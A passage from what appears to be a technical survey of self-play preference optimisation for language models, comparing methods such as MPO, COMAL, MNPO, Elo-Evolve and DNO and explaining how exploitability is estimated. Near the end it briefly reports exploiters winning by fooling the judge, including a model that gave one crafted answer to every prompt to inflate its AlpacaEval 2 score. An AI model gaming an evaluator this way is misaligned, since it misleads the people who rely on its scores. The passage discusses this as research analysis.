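Replacing the anchor after each game limits how far the policy moves in one game, but not how far it moves over many games. Suppose the judge wrongly prefers a strange answer to every ordinary one 99% of the time, and rates all ordinary answers equal. The reference model gives the strange answer one time in a million. If the reference model stays the anchor and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy gives the strange answer 0.013% of the time. If each game's equilibrium policy becomes the next game's anchor, the strange answer's share rises to 1.8% after the second game, 71% after the third and 99.7% after the fourth.

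Liu and colleagues prove that the KL divergences between successive policies sum to at most the divergence of the equilibrium from the starting model. This means the policy can't wander endlessly, but it doesn't protect against the strange answer here, because that answer is the equilibrium.

### MPO in practice

MPO's algorithm differs from its theory in the way the last table illustrates. The convergence proof is based on win rates against the current policy. The algorithm instead samples rival answers from a snapshot, which also serves as the anchor, and replaces that snapshot after a set number of updates. Tang and colleagues similarly criticise MPO, arguing that it in effect follows multiplicative weights with several policy updates per round. Real training stops short of a complete best response, so MPO need not cycle, but the convergence theorem doesn't apply to the algorithm as run.

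Wang and colleagues motivate the method with Kuhn poker, a simple three-card game with hidden cards. Their plots of the duality gap during training show that the final policies of standard deep reinforcement learning methods converge poorly. This shows that the problem exists in a small game, but it is little evidence of how often the problem arises with language models.

For their safety experiment, they trained Gemma-2B for three rounds on prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. A separate cost model scored the answers, with lower scores meaning safer ones, and GPT-4o compared each model with the starting model.

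| Model | Cost, PKU-SafeRLHF prompts | Cost, HH-Harmless prompts | GPT-4o: wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.37 | 11.33 | – |
| Round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8% / 21.7% |
| Round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9% / 10.8% |
| Round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5% / 9.6% |
| No self-play, same number of prompts | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1% / 15.7% |

Training without self-play on three rounds' worth of prompts did about as well on the cost model as one round of MPO. Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy can overfit to a fixed opponent. Another explanation is that a fixed anchor caps how far the odds between answers can move, and each new anchor raises the cap. MPO replaces the opponent and anchor together, so the result fits both explanations. Wang and colleagues also report that the policy did clearly worse when they fixed only the anchor, which suggests that the anchor explains at least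 part of the gap.

The form of the penalty mattered just as much. A variant called MPO-RT subtracts the penalty from the reward instead of adding it to the loss. Wang and colleagues describe the two forms as equivalent in theory, but MPO-RT finished at −4.81 on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, against −11.38 for MPO, though its penalty coefficient was also one tenth of MPO's.

General abilities improved only slightly. After four rounds with Llama-3-8B, the average over six difficult benchmarks rose from 33.2 to 34.0, while the score on MUSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, fell from 42.3 to 40.9. The moving anchor therefore didn't cause a general loss of ability in this run.

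### COMAL and its claim about earlier methods

Liu and colleagues argue that earlier self-play methods either diverge or solve only a modified game. They test this on three answers that beat one another in a cycle, with win probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. At equilibrium, the answers are chosen with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. SPPO, repeated IPO and repeated DPO all moved away from this equilibrium, and INPO settled at a different point. COMAL reached the equilibrium in a run of 200 games with 25 updates each.

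The claim is accurate for this game, but solving the modified game still removes most of the starting policy's exploitability. At the τ = 0.1 used in the test, INPO ends at a policy that gives the three answers about 27%, 28% and 45% of the time. That policy loses 53% of comparisons to its best challenger, compared with 64% for the starting policy.

The claim has several exceptions. Multiplicative-weights methods converge on their own under Bradley–Terry preferences. Nash-MD with shrinking steps converges in the regularised game, as Liu and colleagues say in their text, although their summary table lists it as not converging. Optimistic methods such as ONPO reach the unregularised equilibrium under certain conditions, but Liu and colleagues describe these as concurrent or later work.

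Their language-model experiments compare three anchor schedules, all with the current policy as opponent. Each run could last up to 18 iterations, and COMAL replaced its anchor every six. In the table, COMAL's win rates come from the training judge and the two benchmark scores come from GPT-4. Each cell gives the Llama-3-8B result first and the Qwen2.5-7B result second.

| Method | Anchor | COMAL's win rate against it | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
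|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Reference model | 64.2% / 57.9% | 51.6 / 39.8 | 41.0 / 62.2 |
| Repeated IPO | Replaced every iteration | 60.2% / 56.9% | 50.6 / 42.9 | 43.8 / 64.5 |
| COMAL | Replaced every six iterations | – | 53.5 / 42.2 | 41.3 / 63.0 |

The Qwen runs are the cleaner comparison because all three methods used the same step size. In the Llama runs, INPO and repeated IPO got worse after six iterations, so Liu and colleagues used the sixth checkpoint of each. They continued training COMAL after its sixth iteration with a step size 50 times smaller. They didn't try this reduction with the other two methods, which could explain much of COMAL's lead on Llama.

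COMAL's advantage over repeated IPO also depends on the judge. With GPT-4 as the judge, repeated IPO is ahead on three of the four benchmark results, while COMAL beats INPO on all four, but by only 0.3 to 2.4 points. INPO's fixed anchor didn't protect other abilities any better. Llama scored 77.0 on GSM8K before training, 77.5 after COMAL and 73.0 after INPO.

None of this tests COMAL's remedy for cycles, because the training judge can't produce them. The judge averages the win probabilities of two Bradley–Terry reward models with equal weight. This average exceeds one half exactly when the two score gaps add up to more than zero, so the answer with the higher total score is always more likely to win. Liu and colleagues show that a mixture of two such models can produce cycles, but their example uses weights of 0.6 and 0.4. With equal weights and no ties, one answer to each prompt beats all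 the others, which also violates the theorem's assumption about the equilibrium.

The difference between the two targets is unlikely to explain the Qwen result either. INPO's penalty there was about τ = 0.0007. By the inequality for challengers, COMAL could win 57.9% of comparisons against INPO's true equilibrium only if its KL divergence from the reference model were at least 118 higher than the equilibrium's. It seems more likely that INPO was still far from its equilibrium after 18 iterations, and that the fresh anchor helped COMAL learn faster.

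### When the modified game is the right one

Liu and colleagues object that a regularised equilibrium no longer guarantees a win rate of at least half against every policy. The guarantee is lost against policies further from the reference model, which a learned judge is least able to assess. A developer who distrusts the judge on unfamiliar answers may reasonably prefer the regularised game.

Tang and colleagues illustrate this with a small numerical game in which the training payoff differs from the true one. Self-play without a penalty moves towards the equilibrium of the wrong payoff, while a well-tuned penalty stops it near the true equilibrium. They placed the reference point and the wrong equilibrium on opposite sides of the true one, so some pull towards the reference point was bound to help. If the reference point had been on the same side as the wrong equilibrium, or had been a poor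 policy, the same pull could have kept the policy away from the true equilibrium.

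## Populations of models as opponents

A policy trained against one opponent may do well only against that opponent, so several methods draw opponents from a group of models, called a population or pool.

### Three kinds of population

An opponent pool can contain past versions of the policy, frozen models from elsewhere, or other models that train at the same time. If the pool keeps every past version with equal weight, fictitious play guarantees that the average policy approaches the equilibrium.

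A frozen outside pool has no such guarantee, even if its members are ideal. Suppose it contains three models that always answer A, B and C respectively, and training draws each equally often. This mixture is the equilibrium, so every answer wins half its comparisons and training gives the policy no reason to favour any of them. With any KL penalty, the policy stays at the reference model. If training drew the A model slightly more often, the best response without a penalty would be to always answer C. A trainer could get a guarantee by shifting weight towards whichever members beat the policy most often, but that guarantee would cover only opponents built from the pool.

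Models that train together have a guarantee, although again only for an average. Let n policies each train against the average of the others, with the same judge and a no-regret rule. For every policy i and any fixed challenger π,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i} P(\pi \succ \pi_{j,t}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i} P(\pi_{i,t} \succ \pi_{j,t}) + \varepsilon_T$$

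When we average over i, the left side becomes the challenger's win rate against π̄, the average of all policies over all rounds. On the right, the two win rates in each pair of policies add up to 1, so their average is ½. This gives P(π ≻ π̄) ≤ ½ + ε_T, the same bound as for one policy in self-play. The bound limits how exploitable the group's average is, but any single member may still be easy to beat.

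| Population | What training aims at | Equilibrium guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions, equally weighted | Best response to the policy's history | For the average policy |
| Frozen outside models | Best response to one fixed mixture | None |
| Models trained together, one judge | Doing well against the current group | For the average over members and rounds |
| Models trained together, different judges | Each member's own objective | None in general |

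### Is a group different from one mixed opponent?

If the judge compares two answers at a time, a group of opponents with weights w_j is equivalent to a single mixed one:

$$\sum_j w_j\, P(y \succ \pi_j) = P\Big(y \succ \sum_j w_j \pi_j\Big)$$

The policy doesn't know which opponent it faces, so its training objective depends only on the overall distribution of the opponents' answers. Comparing each of the policy's answers with answers from several opponents reduces noise but doesn't change that objective.

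The equivalence no longer holds if the judge picks the best answer from a group. Suppose 40% of judges rank answer X above Y and Z, and 60% rank it last. Within each set of judges, half prefer Y to Z and half prefer Z to Y. X loses 60% of its comparisons with either rival, so a policy at the equilibrium of the two-player game never gives it. But X is the most common first choice, with 40% against 30% each for Y and Z.

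Now suppose three players each submit an answer, and players who submit the same answer share any win. In one equilibrium, every player gives X 20% of the time. In another, one player always gives X, one always gives Y and one always gives Z. The player who always gives X wins 40% of these three-way contests but has an exploitability of 0.1 in the two-player game. A group contest can therefore reward answers that a large minority loves and most people dislike.

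### MNPO and its equilibrium

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, define a game of this kind. Each of n players maximises

$$J(\pi_i) = P\big(\pi_i \succ \{\pi_j\}_{j\ne i}\big) - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i, \mu)$$

where the first term is the probability that the judge prefers player i's answer to all the others. At equilibrium, no player can increase J by changing its own policy. If all players use the same policy, each wins 1/n of the time. Wu, Huang and colleagues argue from the game's symmetry that the equilibrium policies must be identical, but the second equilibrium above is a counterexample, at least without a penalty.

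The MNPO algorithm replaces the group contest with pairwise win rates:

$$\pi_{i,t+1}(y) \propto \Big(\prod_{j\ne i} \pi_{j,t}(y)\Big)^{\frac{1}{n-1}} \exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i} P(y \succ \pi_{j,t})\Big)$$

The exponential contains the win rate against one mixed opponent. The factor multiplying it is the geometric mean of the opponents' policies, which acts as the anchor.

If all players start from the same model and follow this rule, they stay identical, and the formula reduces to SPPO's multiplicative-weights update for any number of players. The convergence argument adds little beyond this case because it relies on a regret bound for players who update from their own last policy. Here each player updates from the average of the others' policies, which matches the bound's assumption only when all the policies are identical.

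### Old checkpoints as anchors

In practice, Wu, Huang and colleagues train a single policy and use its recent checkpoints as the other players. They call this version time-dependent MNPO, or TD-MNPO. With a squared loss, it minimises the average of

$$\left( \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \sum_{j=0}^{n-2} \lambda_j \log\frac{\pi_{t-j}(y_w)}{\pi_{t-j}(y_l)} - \text{target} \right)^2$$

The current policy writes both answers, and the judge compares them. The old checkpoints affect training only through the probabilities they give to those answers, so they are anchors, and the opponent is still the current policy. Wu, Huang and colleagues count models used this way as opponents, so they classify INPO as a three-player game, with the current policy and the reference model as its two opponents.

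The weight λ_j sets how strongly the new policy is pulled toward the checkpoint from j rounds earlier. Wu, Huang and colleagues chose these weights by searching over six values from 0 to 0.9 rather than deriving them from the theory.

Using an old checkpoint as an anchor has a very different effect from using it as an opponent. The table shows the results of short steps (η = 1, no penalty) near the equilibrium of the three-answer example. The last column gives the change in the policy's distance from equilibrium at each step.

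| Use of the previous checkpoint | Opponent | Anchor | Distance per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Current policy | Current policy | +2.6% |
| As anchor | Current policy | Half current, half previous | +0.4% |
| As opponent | Half current, half previous | Current policy | +4.8% |

Anchoring the policy to an older version of itself slows the outward spiral by keeping the policy close to that version, but using an older version as the opponent speeds the spiral up, because the policy learns to beat answers it no longer gives. Look-ahead methods slow the spiral by training the policy against an estimate of its next version.

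### What MNPO gains

The experiments start from Gemma-2-9B-it, an instruction-tuned open model, and run for three rounds. The reward model ArmoRM supplies the training preferences, and GPT-5-mini judges the benchmark responses.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (LC) | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% | 6.86 |
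| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% | 6.95 |
| TD-MNPO | 57.3% | 52.3% | 7.03 |

TD-MNPO comes first on all three benchmarks. Its lead over INPO is small except on Arena-Hard, where it is 4.2 points, though each score there has a sampling error of about 2 points. The tuning also favoured TD-MNPO, because Wu, Huang and colleagues searched for its history weights and step size but took INPO's settings from the INPO paper.

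The broader tests add little support for TD-MNPO. It leads INPO by an average of 0.8 points over seven benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge and common sense, and nearly all of that lead comes from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Wu, Huang and colleagues also point out that TD-MNPO was the only method apart from their own variants to score above zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but its score of 3.33% represents one correct answer out of 30 problems.

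ArmoRM gives each answer a single score, so its preferences can't form a cycle, and these results don't show that more players help with cyclic preferences. They fit a simpler explanation, that a smoother anchor makes a short training run more effective.

A second version, HT-MNPO, comes closer to a real population. It trains three policies together, each with its own reward model, and each policy's anchor is a blend of the others. Because the reward models differ, one player's gain is no longer another's loss. Wu, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this version is not formally guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium, and instead measure how much each player could gain by changing its policy while the others stay fixed.

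The three players scored between 56.0% and 59.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and between 50.3% and 51.2% on Arena-Hard. The fairest comparison is between the ArmoRM player and TD-MNPO, because both trained on ArmoRM. The player scored 0.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.5 higher on MT-Bench's ten-point scale, but 1.3 points lower on Arena-Hard. No run used either of the other two players' reward models without the population, so the population's effect on those players is unknown.

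Wu, Huang and colleagues also describe, but do not test, a version that uses outside language models as opponents. This version also uses the opponents only for their probabilities, and they show that it amounts to learning from several teachers, with a KL penalty towards each.

### Choosing opponents by rating

Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *Elo-Evolve*, use a pool whose members do supply rival answers. The policy starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the pool contains three frozen models. Each model has an Elo rating, as in chess. A player with rating R should beat one with rating R′ with probability

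$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R' - R)/400}}$$

The policy's rating rises when it wins more often than this formula predicts and falls when it wins less. For each prompt, the trainer picks opponent k with probability proportional to exp(−|R(π) − R_k|/T), which favours opponents with ratings near the policy's own. The temperature T controls how strongly. The policy starts at 1350, which gives these probabilities at the first step:

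| Opponent | Assigned rating | T = 20 | T = 200 | T = 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1400 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1700 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2000 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.28 |

Zhao and colleagues present the method as free of the Bradley–Terry assumption. The rewards don't depend on it, because they come straight from wins and losses. But the method uses Elo ratings to choose opponents, and the Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, so the choice still assumes that one number captures each model's strength. The pool's ratings are also guesses based on size and expected ability, and the algorithm updates only the policy's rating.

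The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and a Qwen3-14B judge compares each with the same opponent answer. A winning answer gets a reward of 1 and a losing answer gets 0. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a method called GRPO.

This division weakens the saturation described for the fixed reference model. When the policy wins 98.2% of comparisons, the signal falls to about a quarter of its level at 50%, compared with a fourteenth without the division. But a group gives no signal if every answer in it wins, which would happen in 86% of groups of eight at that win rate. The division also means that training against a population is no longer equivalent to training against one mixed opponent, because the trainer rescales each group before averaging, which gives extra weight to one-sided match-ups.

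### Weaker, equal and stronger opponents

Zhao and colleagues also trained against one opponent at a time. The table gives the range of scores across checkpoints at 100, 300 and 500 steps. The equal-strength opponent is the policy's own starting model, so that run trains against a fixed reference model. The "Scores only" run maximises a reward model's scores with no opponent.

| Opponent | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, LC | MT-Bench |
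|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 33.4% | 33.6% | 7.84 |
| Scores only | 41.3–49.0% | 33.2–37.4% | 7.79–7.91 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (weaker) | 37.6–39.8% | 35.7–37.5% | 7.76–8.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (starting model) | 44.5–49.2% | – | 7.94–8.09 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.8–48.2% | 35.0–35.8% | 7.98–7.99 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9–51.2% | 34.5–36.2% | 7.79–7.96 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.0–46.5% | 32.6–35.9% | 7.81–8.15 |
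| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.5–47.8% | 31.9–36.2% | 7.89–8.02 |
| Elo-based choice, T = 200 | 46.2–51.2% | 35.0–38.0% | 7.82–8.04 |

The weak 1.5-billion-parameter opponent is clearly the worst choice by raw win rate, but after the adjustment for length it has the highest average over the three checkpoints, at 36.8% compared with 36.4% for the Elo-based choice. So most of the apparent benefit of a strong opponent may come from longer answers.

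The training rules make this more likely. To discourage padding, Zhao and colleagues give a reward of zero to any answer more than 300 words longer than the opponent's. The length limit therefore depends on the opponent, and an opponent that writes long answers lets the policy write long ones too.

As an opponent, the starting model did about as well as the 14B and 32B models by raw win rate. It was the worst opponent in the summarisation sweep by Munos and colleagues, but those runs were much longer, so the weak signal from an easily beaten opponent had more time to affect the results.

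Zhao and colleagues conclude that training on scores is worse than training against a fixed opponent, which is worse than choosing opponents by rating. The first comparison doesn't hold at step 500, where the scores-only run beats the runs against Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-8B on both versions of AlpacaEval. The second has some support, since the Elo-based run ties with the run against the 32B opponent on raw win rate at step 500 and leads it by 2.5 points after length adjustment. But each setting has only one run, and a score on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts has a sampling error of nearly 2 points.

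The judge may also limit what the policy can learn from any opponent. On creative-writing answers that experts had rated from 1 to 5, the judge picked the better of two answers only 55% of the time when the ratings were one point apart, and 56% when they were four points apart. Pairing the policy with a much stronger or weaker model therefore didn't guarantee a more reliable judgment.

### The temperature test and the opponent that could not decline

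In the temperature test, the policy at T = 20 faced almost only the 14B model at first, then briefly the 32B model, then only Qwen3-8B. At T = 200 the same shift was gradual, and at T = 2000 each opponent got roughly a third of the comparisons throughout. The policy's final rating was 2400 at T = 20, 2300 at T = 200 and 2000 at T = 2000.

These ratings depend on which opponents the policy faced, so they aren't a fair measure of success. A policy that beats each of the three pool members 85% of the time would reach a rating of about 2300 by playing only Qwen3-8B and about 2110 by playing all three equally. A low temperature can therefore raise the rating without improving the policy.

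On AlpacaEval, by contrast, the policy's win rate at T = 20 dropped from 50.8% to 43.6% at step 900. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to Qwen3-8B, the only opponent by then, which they say had itself deteriorated. They give the same explanation for a fall in the Elo-based run's MT-Bench score at step 500, saying that Qwen3-8B "degraded significantly" from 8.15 to 7.86.

Qwen3-8B was frozen, and the trainer generated and stored all its answers in advance, so it couldn't deteriorate. The Qwen2.5-7B policy trained against it scored 8.15 at step 300 and 7.86 at step 500.

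In both cases, a policy trains mainly against one model's stored answers and then gets worse on a benchmark. The policy may have learned to exploit how the judge evaluates those particular answers, or training may have become unstable. Either could be a reason to keep several opponents, as in the T = 200 run, but one run per temperature is too few to be sure.

### Four ways to match models that train together

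*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a pool of different models. Two models answer a prompt, and the rest score both answers from 1 to 10. Each score is weighted by the judge's reputation, a rating based on past results. In one version, every model in the pool then trains with DPO on the winning and losing answers. In the other, the models train with GRPO on the judges' scores.

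The name comes from Stackelberg games, in which a leader moves first and followers respond. The leader here is an algorithm that chooses the prompts. Hahn and colleagues describe the end point as a Stackelberg equilibrium between the leader and the models, but don't prove that training reaches one. The preference game keeps changing because the judges are also in training.

They tested four rules for matching opponents, using eight models and MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The best untrained model scored 0.857.

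| Reputation gap between the two models | Rounds of training | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starts large, shrinks (default) | 8 | 0.865 |
| Starts small, grows | 2 | 0.878 |
| Always as small as possible | 2 | 0.875 |
| Always as large as possible | 2 | 0.861 |

Hahn and colleagues suggest that moving gradually to harder opponents helps and that too many very hard ones add noise. Their results can't support either conclusion. They acknowledge that the default ran four times as long as the others. The scores also differ by at most 0.017, or about 16 of the 956 test problems, while the 95% interval for a single score is about ±0.02.

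Other figures in the paper vary by as much. In the main results, the default rule scores 0.884 or 0.889 on the same pool and benchmark, depending on the training method. In another table, the best untrained model scores 0.863, which would put the large-gap rule slightly below the baseline. A test of pool size has the same problem, with scores of 0.875, 0.880 and 0.865 for four, six and eight models.

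A large gap between two models makes the match hard for the weaker one and easy for the stronger one. In the GRPO version, the reward is the judges' score for a model's own answer, so the opponent's answer doesn't directly affect it. Matching affects only which prompts each model trains on and how reputations change.

The paper's main result concerns prompts rather than opponents. The GRPO version beat Sparta Alignment by 2.1% to 7.4% on average across three pools. Sparta Alignment is an earlier method that uses the same matching and reputation rules but chooses prompts at random. It also trains with DPO instead of GRPO.

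### A teacher's answers as outside competition

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, brings in one outside model as a teacher. In theory, DNO uses the same self-play update as SPPO, and each new policy beats the last:

$$P(\pi_{t+1} \succ \pi_t) \ge \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\eta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}, \pi_t)$$

This steady improvement doesn't rule out cycling, since each policy in a cycle can beat the one before it.

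The practical version, DNO-Prct, is where the teacher enters. In the re-implementation by Tsai and colleagues, each round has four steps:

1. The policy writes five answers to each prompt, and the teacher, GPT-4o, contributes one.
2. GPT-4o rates all six side by side on a scale from 0 to 6.
3. Answers rated 5 or more become winners, and answers at least two points lower become losers. A gap of one point is enough if the policy's answer beats the teacher's.
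4. The policy trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, along with some pairs from earlier rounds.

In the original work, this took a 7-billion-parameter model to a length-controlled win rate of 33% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. Tsai and colleagues ran three rounds with far fewer prompts and measured win rates against GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, compared with 37.0% for ordinary offline DPO, and Mistral 7B rose from 6.8% to 18.4%, compared with 7.1%. Answers also grew longer, from about 2,200 to 3,800 characters for Llama and from 1,400 to 7,500 for Mistral. The overlap between teacher and judge may inflate these gains.

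Zhao and colleagues had less success with their own version of DNO, which scored 32.5% on AlpacaEval 2, just below the starting model's 33.4%. Their version differed from the original in an important way, since it used the 14B model as a fixed opponent. Tsai and colleagues also found that the learning rate alone could change win rates by 5 to 10 points, so one weak result is little evidence about DNO.

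### Imitation or competition?

If a teacher's answer wins, training makes the policy more likely to produce it, so the policy imitates the teacher. If it loses, the teacher has acted as an opponent that one of the policy's own answers beat. The table shows how the mix of new training pairs changed.

| Model and round | Teacher beats policy | Policy beats teacher | Policy beats policy |
|---|---|---|---|
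| Llama, round 1 | 51% | 5% | 44% |
| Llama, round 2 | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| Llama, round 3 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Mistral, round 1 | 67% | 4% | 30% |
| Mistral, round 2 | 40% | 11% | 49% |
| Mistral, round 3 | 23% | 9% | 68% |

The first round is mostly imitation and self-play. The teacher often serves as a losing opponent only in later rounds, and mainly for Llama. The smaller gap required when the policy wins somewhat inflates how often the teacher loses.

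Tsai and colleagues tested the teacher's role on Llama in a separate set of runs:

| Training pairs | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.7% | 35.5% | 2,237 |
| All pairs | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Only pairs that the teacher won | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| Teacher always marked as winner | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |

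Without the teacher's answers, the policy keeps 43% of its length-controlled gain but 86% of its raw gain, so how much those answers contribute depends on the measure. The version with all pairs also wrote by far the longest answers, and nobody has checked the length adjustment on answers that long.

Imitation alone, in the fourth row, raises the length-controlled score by 6.3 points. Training without the teacher's answers raises it by 5.3 points, and using all pairs raises it by 12.2, so the teacher's answers and the policy's own seem to contribute different things. But the runs also differ in their number of training pairs, and none isolates the effect of competition. That would require a run that used the teacher's answers only as losers. A run that only fine-tuned the model on the teacher's answers would show how much imitation could improve the score by itself. Tsai and colleagues point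 to earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers outperformed the feedback methods under study.

The teacher also accounts for part of the effect of reusing old pairs. Each round reuses up to 30% of the pairs from the previous round and 15% from the round before that. The run without old pairs started from a different checkpoint. It scored 9.9 points lower in length-controlled win rate and 3.5 points lower in raw win rate than a run with old pairs from that same checkpoint. Tsai and colleagues suggest that old pairs keep the policy from returning to mistakes it has already unlearned.

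The old pairs also include many of the teacher's wins. By the counts for Llama, the third round has about 6,100 new pairs in which the teacher beat the policy, and replay at the full rate would add about 7,600 more. Dropping the old pairs would then remove more than half of that round's imitation data, so the loss from dropping them isn't clear evidence that a policy benefits from facing its own past.

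## Measuring exploitability and judging reported gains

The goal of self-play is a policy that no rival can beat, but researchers usually test the result against a few chosen models. A policy can beat every one of those models and still lose badly to one they didn't test.

### Why there is only a lower bound

In the three-answer example, finding a policy's exploitability means computing three win rates, one for each possible reply, and taking the highest. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about 10⁴⁷⁰ different answers of 100 tokens, so nobody can check them all. Instead, someone has to find a policy π′ that wins. Whatever its win rate turns out to be,

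$$P(\pi' \succ \pi) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \text{exploitability}(\pi)$$

A strong challenger therefore proves that a policy is weak, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is strong.

In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) train a policy for the worst case over both the rival's answers and errors in the judge's probabilities. They could compute that worst case in 60 small games, each with three answers that beat one another in a cycle. A baseline that treated the judge's probabilities as exact ended 0.032 below the best achievable value, while their method came within 0.0014 of it. For summaries written by a language model, they report only head-to-head win rates against a Nash-MD model.

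Their small games also show that a policy's exploitability depends on whose preferences are used to measure it. In each game, two preferences are strong and one is slim. Suppose a judge prefers the first answer to the second 53% of the time, the second to the third 80% of the time, and the third to the first 80% of the time. The equilibrium policy gives the first two answers about 48% each and the third about 5%, and no answer beats it more than half the time under the judge's preferences. If the judge is slightly wrong and the second answer actually beats the first 53% of the time, the second answer beats both others and wins 53% of its comparisons with that policy.

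### Three ways to look for a winning rival

The table shows three kinds of search applied to a policy that always answers C in the original example. The policy's true exploitability is 0.40, and the best reply to it is B.

| Search | Details | Estimated exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament | Rivals: reference model, always A, even mixture | 0 |
| Trained exploiter | Starts from the reference model, penalty τ = 0.1 | 0.40 |
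| Trained exploiter | Starts from the reference model, penalty τ = 1 | 0.02 |
| Sampled answers | Best of five answers from the reference model | 0.40 with probability 83%, otherwise 0 |

**Tournaments.** Against the always-C policy, the reference model wins 38% of comparisons, the always-A policy wins 10%, and the even mixture wins 50%. The always-C policy therefore comes first in this tournament, and only a rival that often answers B would reveal its weakness. Adding an equilibrium policy doesn't help, because the even mixture doesn't exploit other policies, even though it can't be exploited itself.

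*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect in Leduc poker, a game small enough for exact calculation. Against a weak opponent, a near-equilibrium player won only about 30% of what a best response would have won.

A tournament can still show that a losing method is exploitable. In the XSum tournament, online IPO beat Nash-MD-PG 62% of the time, so Nash-MD-PG's exploitability under the PaLM 2 judge is at least about 0.12. The tournament doesn't establish Calandriello and colleagues' conclusion that online IPO and IPO-MD are closer to a Nash optimum than the other methods. No rival beat online IPO, so the results show only that its exploitability is at least zero, which is true of any method.

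**Trained exploiters.** A more demanding test is to freeze the policy and train a new one to beat it. This is the fixed-opponent objective, with the policy under test as the opponent. Timbers and colleagues developed the approach for board and card games, combining reinforcement learning with search. In two small games, their neural-network exploiters recovered 86% to 97% of the exact value.

In Go, they tested their own version of AlphaZero, a program that learns through self-play. It had won every game against two other Go programs, but the exploiter learned to beat it reliably. The exploiter needed much longer to find a winning strategy when the program searched more moves before playing, so the time an exploiter needs is also useful information.

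An exploiter's failure is harder to interpret. In chess, the exploiter beat a version of AlphaZero from early in training but not later versions. Timbers and colleagues think it never won a game against them and so had nothing to learn from. An exploiter for language models can fail in a similar way. If the starting model gave answer B only once in a million samples, an exploiter that learned from 100,000 of its own samples would have about a 10% chance of seeing B.

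The exploiter's penalty also limits how often it wins. With τ = 1 in the example, the exploiter stays so close to the reference model that it gives B only 47% of the time and wins just 52% of comparisons. Exploiters in real runs can also fall short of the best achievable win rate. In the summarisation sweep, the model trained against the starting model beat that model less often than the self-play policy did.

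Language models can learn to exploit other language models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained against a frozen 120-billion-parameter model in a negotiation-style game. It did poorly at first but began to exploit the larger model after about 50 training steps. A new exploiter learned to cooperate instead when its opponent was an agent trained with Advantage Alignment. Both players in that game can gain from cooperation, so the result doesn't carry over directly to preference comparisons, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

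An exploiter may also win by fooling the judge. The Go exploiter won because the computer scoring rules counted dead stones. Human players would have removed them and given AlphaZero the win. AlpacaEval 2 has a similar weakness. Tsai and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2025), whose model gave the same specially crafted answer to every prompt and reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. A second judge should therefore check any exploiter's wins.

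**Sampled answers.** The search that uses the least compute draws many answers to each prompt, compares each one with the frozen policy's answers, and keeps the best. It can find only answers that the sampling model gives reasonably often. It can also overstate exploitability. Suppose that 64 candidate answers all have a true win rate of 50%, and a judge compares each with 20 of the policy's answers, picking a winner each time. The best candidate will appear to win about 76% of the time by luck. Choosing the candidate with one set of comparisons and measuring its win rate with another avoids this error.

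Search rules that rely on guesses about the opponent have uneven results. Timbers and colleagues compared their trained exploiter with local best response, a short search that uses a rule of thumb from poker. Local best response found 65% of the true exploitability of a player that chose moves at random, while the trained exploiter found 99%. Against a player that always called, local best response found 99% and the trained exploiter 69%. Since each search gives a lower bound on exploitability, an experimenter can run several and keep the highest bound if fresh comparisons confirm it.

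### Solving the game over sampled answers

Sampling can also be a way of choosing answers. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, leave the language model unchanged and solve a small preference game for each prompt:

1. The model writes N answers, 64 in most experiments.
2. A preference model judges every pair. For 64 answers, this takes 2,016 judgements.
3. A linear program finds the equilibrium of the resulting game, and the method draws its final answer from that distribution.

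They call this Best-of-Nash. A second version replaces the linear program with repeated optimistic updates, much like ONPO's, and averages the results.

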